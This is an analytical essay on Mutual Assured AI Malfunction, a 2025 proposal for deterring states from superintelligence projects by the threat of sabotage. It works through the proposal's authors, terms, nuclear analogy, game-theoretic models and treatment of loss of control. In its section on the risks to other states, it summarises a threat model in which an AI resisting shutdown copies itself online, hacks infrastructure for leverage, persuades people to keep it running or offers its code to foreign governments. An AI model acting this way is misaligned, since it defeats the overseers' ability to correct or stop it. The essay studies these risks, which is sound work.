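# Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: deterring superintelligence by threat of sabotage, and the place of uncontrolled AI in it

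## The 2025 proposal and the ideas it rests on

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a theory of deterrence between states that compete to build advanced artificial intelligence. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate the others through AI must expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on datacenters, which can deter it from trying. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced the idea and modelled its name on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. The paper gives rivals two reasons to act. A state that controls a vastly superhuman AI could overpower everyone else, and a state that loses control of one could endanger everyone, including itself. These dangers can call for different policies, so it matters which one the proposal mainly rests on.

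### The paper and its authors

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote a short version for general readers and a longer "expert version", which they posted as a preprint on 7 March 2025 and revised on 14 April. Hendrycks announced the paper to AI safety researchers in a forum post, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). Later that month he explained the timing in an interview with Kevin Frazier of the legal publication Lawfare, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025). He said that AI models that reason step by step were improving quickly at software engineering and science, and that the gap between the United States and China had narrowed so far that a plan to race ahead no longer looked robust. He wanted a strategy to be "lying around" by the time people began to ask what to do.

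Hendrycks founded and directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does research and advocacy on the risks of AI. The ChinaTalk podcast episode in which he discussed the paper, *Superintelligence Strategy with Dan Hendrycks*, also introduced him as an adviser to Scale AI and to Elon Musk's AI company, xAI.

Schmidt ran Google from 2001 to 2011, then chaired Google and its parent company, Alphabet, until 2017. He now invests heavily in AI. According to Mint's *Who is Eric Schmidt?*, which relays an October 2026 Bloomberg report, he put tens of millions of dollars into Anthropic in 2021 and holds about 1% of the company, worth nearly $10 billion at its recent valuation of $965 billion. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources and could not establish whether he had sold any of his original holding. He has also invested in the AI developers Mistral AI, Reflection AI and World Labs. He leads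 the rocket company Relativity Space, which has a NASA contract (Kovac, 2026, *Ex-Google CEO's Relativity Space selected for upcoming NASA Mars orbiter mission*).

Wang co-founded Scale AI in 2016 and was its chief executive when the paper was published. Scale prepares training data for AI developers and also serves government clients. In April 2025, the month the paper was revised, Mark Zuckerberg approached him about Meta's AI work, according to Exame's *Como um jovem de 28 anos conquistou Zuckerberg e virou peça-chave* (2026). Meta then paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, and Wang left to run Meta Superintelligence Labs while keeping a seat on Scale's board. By October 2026, people close to Meta's AI operation were naming him as a possible successor to Zuckerberg, according to a Financial Times report that Infobae relayed in *Quién es Alexandr Wang, el joven prodigio de IA en Meta* (2026).

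All three authors had worked for AI companies, advised them or invested in them, but the proposal is hard to explain by those interests alone. Its industrial policy would bring business to chipmakers and to data suppliers with government customers, such as Scale, but its deterrence policy would expose a laboratory like Wang's to sabotage if foreign governments came to believe that the United States was using it to seek dominance.

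*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), published in September 2025, is the fullest reply to the paper's critics. It appeared in *AI Frontiers*, a magazine that Hendrycks edits and his Center for AI Safety funds. Adam Khoja is a researcher at the center. The paper's other two authors, Schmidt and Wang, did not sign the essay, and there is no public sign of whether they agree with it where it departs from the paper.

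### The basic terms

Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence as "AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". This requires more than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which people often take to mean roughly human ability at intellectual work, although Hendrycks complained to Frazier and colleagues that the definition of AGI keeps changing. Superintelligence also differs from "transformative AI", a term for AI with large economic effects. If bureaucracy kept a superintelligent system out of use, the system would not be transformative, but a rival would still have reason to fear it.

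For practical purposes, Hendrycks prefers to talk about particular capabilities, because AI systems are very good at some things and poor at others. Which policy applies depends on the capability. An AI with expert knowledge of virology would mainly help terrorists and other rogue actors, since a superpower has little use for a "poor man's atom bomb", so he expects the great powers to cooperate in that case. But an AI that could locate submerged nuclear submarines would threaten a superpower's ability to strike back after an attack, and he expects that sort of capability to provoke sabotage.

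The proposal's expected route to superintelligence is an *intelligence recursion*, which Hendrycks and Khoja describe as "fully autonomous AI research and development". In present-day research, by contrast, AI assists human scientists. Hendrycks gave Frazier an illustration with round numbers. OpenAI might have some 200 researchers, but with an AI that does research well, it could run 100,000 copies in parallel, each working around the clock at 100 times human speed. That would equal the labour of ten million people. Progress would not rise in the same proportion, because experiments also need computing power, but a lead of a few months might still become too large to close.

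*Loss of control* means that humans can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system or a group of AI systems. An intelligence recursion raises this danger because, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue, AI systems would have broad freedom to design their successors with little human supervision.

If the developing state keeps control of its AI, the danger to other states is a *strategic monopoly*, in which it completely dominates them and can nullify their nuclear weapons. This would not require any single superweapon. Hendrycks and Khoja put more weight on the general advantage of producing military breakthroughs faster than anyone can counter them.

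Finally, a *destabilizing AI project* is one that rivals judge to threaten their survival, through dominance or loss of control. A project may be destabilizing even if the government running it believes it is peaceful and safe, because the response depends on what rivals believe.

### The nuclear model

Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), each of two nuclear powers could still destroy the other after a surprise attack, an ability called second-strike capability. Neither side can gain by striking first, so neither does. The peace depends on both populations remaining exposed to attack.

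A good defence can therefore be dangerous. If one side built a shield that stopped most incoming missiles, it could attack and then absorb the weakened reply. The other side, seeing the shield go up, would have reason to build many more missiles or to strike before it was finished. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted each country to a token missile defence and so left both open to retaliation. The United States withdrew from it in 2002. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the treaty as a precedent for stability through shared vulnerability, and argue that states should refrain from making their AI projects proof against sabotage, just as the superpowers refrained from making their cities proof against missiles. Hendrycks also fears that a superintelligence could produce an effective missile defence, which would bring back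 the problem the treaty was meant to prevent.

The authors acknowledge a large gap in the analogy. Nuclear deterrence threatens to destroy an attacker in retaliation, whereas MAIM threatens to disable a project preemptively, before it achieves superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran from developing a nuclear weapon.

Suppose a state values success at V, must spend C on the project, and expects to succeed with probability p. Trying is worthwhile as long as pV is greater than C. Threatening nuclear retaliation, which strategists call deterrence by punishment, adds the prospect of an enormous loss. Threatening sabotage, which they call deterrence by denial, mostly lowers p. It may also raise C, since a state that expects sabotage has to pay for protection. When the prize is world dominance, or escape from someone else's, V may be so large that even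 a small p justifies the attempt. Sabotage therefore has to be very likely to work before the threat of it can deter a determined state.

Nuclear retaliation requires a state to survive a first strike and know who launched it, but preemptive sabotage requires neither. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that a state may hold back from a project it expects to lose even if it could never prove who sabotaged it. They also set MAIM a more modest goal. MAD has helped prevent nuclear war for decades, while MAIM would only have to hold off destabilizing projects for some years, until states could move to an arrangement they can verify.

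For these reasons Hendrycks and Khoja call the parallel with MAD "pedagogical" and reject criticisms that measure MAIM against the conditions of nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks had already told Frazier and colleagues that he used the acronym largely to allude to MAD, and that the real common element was shared vulnerability, which also deters great powers from attacking each other's electricity grids. This is a fair reply to those criticisms, but if MAIM does not work the way MAD does, the long nuclear peace is no evidence that MAIM would succeed. The case for MAIM then has to rest on how easily rivals can see an AI project, how easily they can damage it, and how much they fear it.

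### The three-part strategy and its competitors

Deterrence is one of three parts of a larger plan. The second, *nonproliferation*, aims to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* lists three measures for this. Governments would track advanced AI chips and stop smuggling. Developers would guard their models' weights (the numbers, learned in training, that make up a model) like classified intelligence. They would also build in safeguards against misuse, much as DNA synthesis firms screen orders for dangerous sequences. The third part, *competitiveness*, covers AI in the armed forces, domestic chip factories as insurance against an invasion of Taiwan, legal rules for AI agents, and policies to soften the political effects of automation.

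Deterrence and nonproliferation conflict over security. Rivals can only deter a project that they can see, and tight security around a laboratory keeps out foreign intelligence services as well as thieves. Replying to Frazier, Hendrycks argued for limiting how far security should go. Protection strong enough to keep out a superpower would take many years, would deprive American companies of much of their workforce, since many leading researchers are Chinese nationals, and would in his view make the standoff less stable. On that reading, the weights are meant to be safe from a terrorist group but still within reach of a major state. It is doubtful that one set of precautions can do both, because a capable criminal group may be able to exploit the same weakness as a foreign agency.

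Hendrycks does not expect companies to slow down voluntarily. He wants states to compete with each other in robotics, chips and drones instead of racing for sole possession of superintelligence.

Hendrycks and colleagues present the plan as an alternative to three existing strategies. The first, which they call *hands-off*, involves no testing requirements for AI developers, no export controls on chips, and open release of model weights. They object that it would arm both rogue actors and rival states.

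The second is a *voluntary moratorium*, under which developers or states would stop development, either at once or when tests revealed a hazardous capability. The paper's objection is that armed forces want those very capabilities, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. In November 2026, however, Hendrycks called for a pause on frontier AI training (Constantin 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). Max Hodak, a neurotechnology entrepreneur, objected on the same panel that a training ban would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state". Hendrycks's call need not contradict the paper, which objects to pauses that rest on goodwill. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise doubted that wary rivals would accept a halt without a reliable way to detect and block violations. A pause backed by inspections and a credible threat would be compatible with MAIM, and perhaps a late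 stage of it.

The third is *monopoly*, in which one project secures control of advanced AI for one country. The paper is referring to the Manhattan Project for AI that a commission advising the US Congress recommended in 2024. Hendrycks told Frazier that such a project could not stay secret, because satellites would spot the datacenter and people would notice if several hundred top researchers disappeared. China would then have to choose between submitting to whatever the project produced and stopping it. MAIM grows out of this objection. The paper argues that if rivals would sabotage a bid for monopoly anyway, states should plan for it.

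### Description or recommendation

That reasoning leaves it unclear whether MAIM is a prediction about how states will behave or advice about how they should. According to the paper's abstract, MAIM "already describes the strategic picture AI superpowers find themselves in", and the body repeats the claim under the heading "MAIM Is the Default". Yet about two weeks after publication, Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he was describing "where the world might be at later". He did not think China was paying attention to the idea, and he expected governments to act on it only once more of their decision-makers believed that very powerful AI might arrive this decade.

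These statements are compatible if "already" refers to means and motives. AI projects were open to sabotage in 2025, and a state that understood what superintelligence could do would have had a motive to sabotage them. But deterrence also requires that someone threaten sabotage, or that the other side at least suspect a threat, and Hendrycks's own account implies that neither had happened. The paper's "default" is closer to a forecast that depends on governments coming to see AI as its authors do.

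In a later essay, Hendrycks and Khoja instead describe the default as "unstructured preemption", in which states attack each other's projects on poor information, and MAIM as a more stable arrangement that policy can make out of it. They write that MAIM "advocates" an escalation ladder (an agreed order of responses, from mild to severe), talks to clarify red lines, restraint in hardening datacenters, and verification. This makes MAIM a recommendation, which is how others had read it from early on. Varun Krovi, who heads the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of Hendrycks's center, called the paper "a call to action" in the fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety's Superintelligence Strategy paper* and urged policymakers to carry it out. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise presents MAIM as a regime that major powers would set up out of self-interest.

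Hendrycks and Khoja answer the objection that sabotage could start a war by arguing that the race to superintelligence creates this risk with or without MAIM. That answer works for MAIM as a forecast, but it does not settle whether the recommended measures lower the risk, which has to be argued separately for each measure.

In an appendix of frequently asked questions, Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they advocate attacks on AI projects. They do not call for a strike on any project now under way, but they do want states to be able to carry one out. Hendrycks told Frazier that the United States should get better at spying on foreign AI programs and should develop cyberattacks against datacenters and the power plants that supply them, partly so that nobody has to resort to missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja would approve of an attack if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were designing the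 next generation of AI on their own. In that case, they write, "disruption would clearly be warranted".

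## Why a rival's project is a threat whether or not it stays under control

Governments disagree about how hard it would be to control a superintelligence, and many have no settled view. Hendrycks and colleagues offer them a reason to stop a rival's project in either case. Set out step by step, their argument is:

1. If a project reaches superintelligence, its builder either keeps control of the system or loses it.
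2. If the builder keeps control, it can dominate every other state.
3. If the builder loses control, the system endangers every state, including the builder.
4. Either outcome would be worse for a rival than the likely consequences of sabotaging the project.
5. A rival therefore has reason to sabotage the project, whatever it thinks the chances of control are.

The second premise is partly about trust. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that Russia, for example, would not trust an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes, so it would have to plan for the worst use.

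The third premise requires that an accident in one country's laboratory reach other countries. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes several ways this could happen. A system whose goals would be thwarted by a shutdown could copy itself across the internet, hack into critical infrastructure to gain bargaining power, or persuade people to leave it running. The paper also repeats Lukas Gloor's suggestion that it could send its source code and engineering instructions to weaker foreign governments and offer to help them dominate the world. Even a system that isn't hostile could do great harm by using up resources that people need. Experts disagree about how likely this is. The paper quotes a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be very confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or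 that it poses none.

Whatever the answer to that question, the argument works only if the fourth premise is true. That premise is the easiest to doubt, because sabotage can fail, the project might have failed anyway, and an attack on a nuclear power could start a war.

### A simple model of the rival's choice

Some algebra shows how these considerations combine. The model below is only an illustration and does not come from the 2025 paper. Let s be the chance that sabotage works, q the chance that the project would otherwise reach superintelligence, and c the chance that its builder would keep control. D is the harm to the rival if the builder keeps control, U is the harm if the builder loses it, and K is the cost to the rival of acting, including the risk of retaliation. The rival gains from sabotage when

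s × q × [cD + (1 − c)U] > K

The term in square brackets is the harm the rival expects if the project succeeds. Multiplying by q allows for the chance that the project fails by itself, and multiplying by s allows for the chance that the sabotage fails.

Suppose sabotage works half the time (s = 0.5), the project has a 30% chance of success (q = 0.3), loss of control counts as a harm of 100, and carrying out the sabotage counts as a harm of 10 to the state that does it. A hostile great power might put the harm of domination at 80, while an ally of the builder that expects fairly good treatment might put it at 10.

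| State | D | c | Expected harm averted | Does it gain from sabotage at a cost of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile power | 80 | 0.9 | 12.3 | Yes |
| Hostile power | 80 | 0.1 | 14.7 | Yes |
| Ally | 10 | 0.9 | 2.85 | No |
| Ally | 10 | 0.1 | 13.65 | Yes |

With these figures, sabotage is worthwhile when the bracket is above about 67. The hostile power's bracket is always between 80 and 100, so it gains from sabotage at any value of c. The ally's bracket rises above 67 only if c is below about 0.37, so the ally has to think loss of control more likely than not. Hendrycks and Khoja write that "even allies would justifiably be gravely concerned" if a state began an intelligence recursion. In this example, an ally that saw a 30% chance of disaster could be gravely concerned and still have no reason to sabotage the project. It would also have less risky ways to object, such as diplomatic pressure.

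The hostile power's reason for acting changes with c even though its decision does not. When it expects the builder to keep control (c = 0.9), domination accounts for 10.8 of the 12.3 and would justify sabotage on its own. When it expects the builder to lose control (c = 0.1), loss of control accounts for 13.5 of the 14.7. Two governments could therefore support the same act of sabotage for different reasons. If the builder later found a convincing method of control, the government that feared loss of control would worry less, while the one that feared domination would worry more.

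The losses a state expects from acting matter at least as much as either fear. With these values of s and q, the harm averted can never exceed 15, even if loss of control is certain, so a state that expects to lose more than 15 from a missile strike would never launch one. If a covert cyberattack brings a loss of only 2, even the ally gains from it overall at c = 0.9. The fourth premise is therefore much easier to accept for deniable interference with small expected losses than for open attack. The model also overstates the benefit of sabotage that only delays a project, because it treats success as permanent.

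The builder could try to lower D, making sabotage less attractive, by promising not to exploit its advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) concludes that it would be difficult for the United States to make such a promise credible if adversaries were very confident that it would gain a decisive lead and use it to "trample" them. If they were uncertain, which the paper treats as more realistic, a promise backed by suitable mechanisms could keep their fear below the level at which they would go to war.

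In the model, a modest reassurance can be enough if the rival trusts the technology. At c = 0.9, lowering D from 80 to 60 reduces the harm averted to 9.6, just under the cost of acting. At c = 0.5, D would have to fall to about 33. Once c is below one third, no promise is enough, because the rival's fear is no longer about the builder's intentions. To reassure its rivals fully, a government would have to convince them both that it could control its AI and that it meant them no harm.

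### Why a builder would take the risk

Loss of control would also harm the builder. A government that believed its own project was likely to escape control, and had no other reason to continue, would stop without any threat from abroad. Threatening it over this risk only makes sense if it underestimates the danger or accepts it for the sake of something else.

Someone is likely to underestimate the risk when many groups can each decide to go ahead. Rendall and colleagues point to the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor decides the outcome for all. They cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Even careful governments will disagree about what is safe, so a builder could sincerely put the chance of keeping control at 90% while its rival puts it at 10%.

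A builder that does see the danger may accept it out of fear of its rival. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials in an AI race might tolerate a "double-digit" percentage risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind, an attitude Cold War Americans expressed as "Better dead than Red". They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, where some physicists worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, considered any chance above three in a million too high, and a 10% risk is more than 30,000 times that limit.

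*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) shows how a government could decide to accept a risk of losing control. Suppose the United States is about to develop superintelligence and estimates a 10% chance of losing control of it in a way that threatens human survival. If it holds back, it estimates a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence. China would then either lose control or gain a decisive military advantage, and the American government regards these as equally bad. The government therefore builds, because waiting doubles the chance of the worst outcome.

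On this reasoning, a state will accept a risk from its own project as high as the chance it gives its rival of building superintelligence. If it thought China had a 50% chance, it would accept a 50% risk. It would keep to Compton's limit only if it put China's chance below three in a million. This follows from treating extinction and domination by a rival as equally bad, which Compton did not. Katzke and Futerman quote him as saying that it was better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. If a government thought extinction ten times worse than Chinese domination, and expected China to keep control of its AI, the same 20% chance of China succeeding would justify only a 2% risk of extinction.

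Some advocates of racing reply that speed can make AI safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that if the United States had a healthy lead, it could spend some of the time gained on making its AI safe. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the government would use the lead this way, since the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would share human aims. A race would also take time and money away from safety research and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on it.

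Katzke and Futerman raise a stronger objection, that the lead might never exist. They see three ways the United States could race without a serious risk of war. China might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then there would be no rival to race against. The project might stay secret, though they and Hendrycks think this unlikely. Or China might hold off attacking because it thought it could win. The race would then be close and the United States would have no time to spare for safety, whereas a comfortable lead would be the most likely to provoke an attack.

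They list three dangers for the builder. The first two are war and loss of control. The third arises even if the project succeeds, because the few people who controlled a superintelligence would hold as much power over their own country as over foreign ones, which would make a coup far easier. Hendrycks and colleagues are similarly pessimistic about an American crash project. In their branching diagram of its possible outcomes, the typical result is severe escalation and the worst is the death of everyone. On one branch, the United States outpaces China and keeps control but gets no superweapon, and relations still deteriorate badly because Beijing treats the attempt as a bid for monopoly.

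Katzke and Futerman argue that because racing is so dangerous, the two states are in a *trust dilemma*, in which each would rather hold back if the other does, and races only for fear that the other will. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table matches their explanation only if the column player's payoff comes first.) If x is the chance that the other side holds back, a state's average payoff is 10x if it holds back and 2x + (1 − x) if it races, so holding back is better when x is above one in nine. Katzke and Futerman conclude that an agreement could hold without perfect inspections.

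That conclusion depends heavily on the payoffs, and their own earlier example supports the opposite one. There, the United States was 80% confident that China would not build a superintelligence but still went ahead, because its own project carried only a 10% risk. It would have needed more than 90% confidence to wait. The two results are consistent only if racing is much more dangerous than the 10% suggests, once war and domestic tyranny are included. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, each state would need to be more than 50% sure that the other would hold back. A government that plays down all three dangers, which is the kind most likely to need deterring, will demand nearly perfect inspections.

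Two other game-theoretic papers disagree about whether fear of disaster can stop a race by itself. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race or pause. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. When both states believe the catastrophe would be bad enough, each prefers to pause for its own sake. When it seems less bad and the two are almost level, both race, because each has a good chance of winning by cutting corners. Between these cases, it can be stable for both to race or both to pause, depending on trust, or a worried leader may pause while the laggard races on in the hope of overtaking it. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors have positions at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

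In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by contrast, a state deploys its AI once the prize is large enough, and that threshold is the same no matter how bad the catastrophe would be, because waiting does not make the catastrophe any less likely. In a nuclear standoff, waiting keeps the peace, so the worse the war would be, the more a state must stand to gain before it strikes first.

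Which of the two results applies depends on whether holding back makes anyone safer, and sabotage could affect that. A state that can stop its rival's project has less to fear from pausing its own. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States would no longer have a reason to gamble if it could cut China's chance of building a superintelligence from 20% to below 10%. Deterrence can therefore reduce the danger of an uncontrolled AI even when governments worry only about each other, provided each believes it can stop the other.

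### Would one state gain a decisive lead?

The argument so far depends on the assumption that the first state to control a superintelligence could dominate the rest. Wildeford and Delaney questioned this about a month after the paper appeared, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They wrote that AI capabilities had been advancing at a "digestible pace", with China only about six months behind the United States, and that no country would get far ahead if this continued. They added that China could probably steal an American model's weights, and so keep up even if its own industry could not. Finally, they argued that a country without superintelligence could probably protect its nuclear weapons well enough to strike back.

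Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two countries are probably only months apart, but they repeat Hendrycks's point to Frazier that an intelligence recursion could make a lead of months too large to close. They quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on the prospect of doing a decade's worth of research in a year. At that rate, a state that began a recursion with a six-month lead would do what used to be five years of research before its rival reached the same starting point. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article also distinguished a gap in time from a gap in capability, and added that stealing the weights could itself count as a maiming attack because it narrows the gap.

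This answers the first doubt if a recursion is that fast, which the evidence so far cannot settle. It leaves the third largely unanswered. Rendall and colleagues report sceptics' view that even brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that nuclear powers could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. For the lead to be decisive, the builder would have to turn five years' worth of research into working weapons, in large numbers, before its rival began a recursion of its own or stole the results. A missile defence that could stop a large nuclear attack looks especially hard to build in six months. A cyberweapon that disabled an opponent's command systems would need much less manufacturing, so it is the more plausible route to sudden dominance.

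Hendrycks and Khoja also reply that states cannot base their security on the hope that AI companies are wrong about automated research. This is a good reason for precautions that would do a state little harm, and a weaker one for attacks that would do it a lot. Suppose that total domination counts as a harm of 100 and that a rival is 90% sure the builder will keep control. With the other values in the model unchanged, sabotage that brings the rival a harm of 10 is worthwhile only if the rival thinks it at least 63% likely that a controlled superintelligence would lead to such domination. If the harm from sabotage is 2, a likelihood of 4% is enough. Wildeford and Delaney's doubts therefore greatly weaken the case for threatening to bomb datacenters but barely weaken the case for threatening to tamper with training runs.

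They matter even less if the rival misjudges the situation. Rendall and colleagues point out that unjustified fears of a first strike could still make states quick to shoot in a crisis. A rival that is wrong about the power of superintelligence may sabotage a project just as readily as one that is right.

A fast leap in capability makes both domination and loss of control more dangerous. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence could give a decisive military advantage only if it arrived through very rapid progress, because with gradual progress other states would keep up or have time to intervene. But rapid progress also leaves little time to develop methods of control, and methods that work on one generation of AI may fail on a much more capable one. An AI that could defeat every army would also do the most damage if it escaped. In the model, a large D tends to come with a small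 c and a large U. A rival that fears an American superweapon therefore has good reason to fear an American accident too, and the case in which domination is the only serious danger is less likely than it might appear from the table.

If progress is slow, both dangers shrink, but the danger of a rival's dominance probably shrinks more than the danger of losing control. Other countries could match the leader's military power, but that would not make anyone's AI easier to control, and several competing projects would create several chances for an accident. A government that agreed with Wildeford and Delaney about dominance would therefore be in much the same position as the ally in the model. It would have little to fear from a rival's success, and its only possible reason to act would be the risk that the rival loses control of its AI. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would work, but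 they share the paper's worry about a misaligned AI that causes a catastrophe "where everyone loses".

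## How much weight the proposal gives to uncontrolled AI

A government that fears only an accident in a rival's laboratory would want a rule that allows sabotage for that reason alone. Whether MAIM allows this depends on which acts provoke sabotage, and Hendrycks and colleagues describe those acts differently in different parts of their paper.

### The wording of the trigger

In the abstract, Hendrycks and colleagues define MAIM as a regime in which rivals respond with sabotage to any "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance". "Unilateral" excludes joint projects by several powers, and "aggressive" describes the builder's aims, not how carefully it works. They list the dangers there as a broken balance of power, conflict between great powers, and rogue actors with expert help in hacking and virology, but do not mention losing control of an AI.

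The executive summary, by contrast, puts loss of control first. It describes a state that loses control of its AI "in a hurried bid for superiority" and so endangers every state, then a state that keeps control and threatens its peers. Rivals may resort to sabotage "in either event". Yet in both cases the state is racing for dominance, and the summary concludes that no power will dare attempt an "outright grab for strategic monopoly". It treats loss of control as one way for such a grab to go wrong. A careless state with no wish to dominate anyone could also lose control of its AI, but the conclusion does not cover that case.

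When Hendrycks reproduced this summary in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, his March 2025 announcement, he wrote that states might sabotage "competing" AI projects. The preprint, as revised in April, has "destabilizing" instead. The April wording suits the argument about control better, because a friendly country's reckless project can be destabilizing without being a strategic competitor, and a rival's project can compete without threatening anyone's survival. Little can be concluded from the difference, because the preprint's version history gives only dates and the revised abstract still defines MAIM by a bid for dominance.

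Superintelligence Strategy gives loss of control more prominence among the threats than among the remedies. Its chapter on threats covers competition between states, terrorism and loss of control, and gives loss of control as many subsections as terrorism and one more than competition. None of the chapters on remedies is devoted to loss of control. Safeguards against it appear in the chapter on nonproliferation, next to safeguards against malicious use, and the chapter on competitiveness discusses how to align AI agents with legal and social constraints.

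### Three routes to losing control

Hendrycks and colleagues describe three ways in which people could lose control of AI. In an *erosion of control*, companies and governments gradually hand over decisions to AI systems to avoid falling behind, until people depend on the systems too much to switch them off. An *unleashed agent* is an autonomous AI system that someone releases without adequate safeguards, and one careless or malicious person may be enough to do this. In an *intelligence recursion*, AI systems design their own successors faster than people can check the results.

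*Superintelligence Strategy* includes a figure that matches dangers to remedies. It assigns only the loss of control over an intelligence recursion to MAIM, and leaves unleashed agents to nonproliferation and the gradual erosion of human control to competitiveness.

This division makes sense given what sabotage can do. A recursion on the scale the proposal describes needs a large datacenter, which a rival can find and damage, and a government or company in charge, which can weigh the threat beforehand. Erosion has no such target, because if thousands of banks, hospitals and ministries each rely a little more on AI every year, no foreign attack on one of them would reverse the trend. The attacker's own country would probably be relying more on AI too. An agent that a lone hacker releases may already have spread before anyone knows where to strike. Hendrycks writes in *On the Rationality of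 Deterring ASI* that powerful states can deter each other in various ways, but that non-state actors cannot be robustly deterred.

Assigning erosion, the loss of human authority to AI, to competitiveness is harder to defend. Under that heading, *Superintelligence Strategy* also calls AI-enabled weapons, and the careful integration of AI into military command, "increasingly essential". It pairs this advice with rules for AI agents and policies on automation, which might slow the loss of human authority. But competitive pressure drives erosion, and the paper wants states to respond to that same pressure, so the part of the strategy meant to contain erosion also contributes to it.

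An accident in an ordinary state laboratory is hard to place in the scheme. Suppose human researchers are still in charge of the work, so there is no recursion, but the system they train is far more capable than they expected and escapes. If this counts as an unleashed agent, the scheme's remedy is nonproliferation, but keeping chips and model weights away from terrorists would not stop a government laboratory from losing control of its own model. Safeguards inside the laboratory might help, but they would depend on the government that runs it. The executive summary's reference to a state that "inadvertently loses control of its AI" covers this accident, so it is broader than the figure.

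The appendix, which lists metrics for the parts of the strategy, puts recursion under nonproliferation. This looks inconsistent with the figure, but the two can be reconciled by separating foreign recursion from domestic. A government can threaten another country's project, which is a matter for MAIM. It has to supervise its own developers, and the technical safeguards for this are in the nonproliferation chapter. On this reading, MAIM covers only foreign projects, even within the one route assigned to it.

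Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that supervision would work well at speed. In a "full-throttle" recursion, they write, losing control is "highly likely and the default". This is their strongest statement on control, and it affects the argument in the executive summary. A state racing for dominance has every reason to run a recursion at full speed, since a slower one might let its rival catch up. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, such a state would probably lose control of its AI and never achieve dominance.

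In the previous section's model, a hostile power put the harm of domination at 80 and the harm of loss of control at 100. The two dangers are equal when the builder has about a 56% chance of keeping control, because 0.56 × 80 is about equal to 0.44 × 100. Below 56%, loss of control is the larger danger. The paper calls loss of control "highly likely", which must mean the chance of keeping control is well under 56%, perhaps 20% or less. On that estimate, even a hostile power should fear a full-speed recursion mainly for the loss of control. For an ally that puts the harm of domination at only 10, loss of control is the larger danger whenever the builder's chance of keeping control is below about 91%.

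### Later statements

From the first week, the proposal's own public summaries emphasized one nation's dominance more than uncontrolled AI. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published in TIME to accompany the launch, warned that automated AI research could give the first nation to have it an expanding lead in offensive and defensive power. It said that rivals might threaten sabotage "rather than cede power", and that motive is fear of a rival's success.

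The Center for AI Safety gave the two dangers equal space in its newsletter, but a few sentences later it described the act that provokes a response as a "bid for AI dominance". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund put even more emphasis on dominance. Its statement defines MAIM by the "aggressive pursuit of AI dominance" and mentions the difficulty of controlling autonomous systems only as one of the subjects the paper examines.

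Two weeks after the launch, Hendrycks gave both reasons in a conversation with Frazier and colleagues, again starting with loss of control. He said the three most-cited AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, all thought people might lose control of an intelligence explosion. Other states would be at risk and "wouldn't like the sound of that". If the builder did keep control, it could turn the system against them. But in summing up, he said states would prevent each other from racing to superintelligence because it "could suddenly alter the balance of power".

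He also said that states would forestall such a project unless it came with "clear benefit sharing or something more multilateral". Sharing the benefits would reassure a country that feared domination but do little for one that feared an accident, because an escaped superintelligence would be just as dangerous to countries that had been promised a share of the profits. He did not say in the interview that the project would also have to be safe, but the paper's conclusion calls for any future recursion to take place in a controlled environment with extensive oversight.

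The emphasis on a dominant rival over uncontrolled AI is plainer in Hendrycks and Khoja's September 2025 reply to critics. They open with a rival that turns an AI lead into an "insurmountable geopolitical advantage". They argue that superweapons could make one state dominant, that nobody could trust that state, and that a recursion is the most plausible way to get there. They then write that a recursion is "also a plausible path to losing control", but support this with only one paragraph and an earlier remark in parentheses. Their moral defense of sabotage relies on dominance alone. They argue that a bid for total dominance is itself coercive, and that threatening to sabotage it is "an effort to maintain some balance of power".

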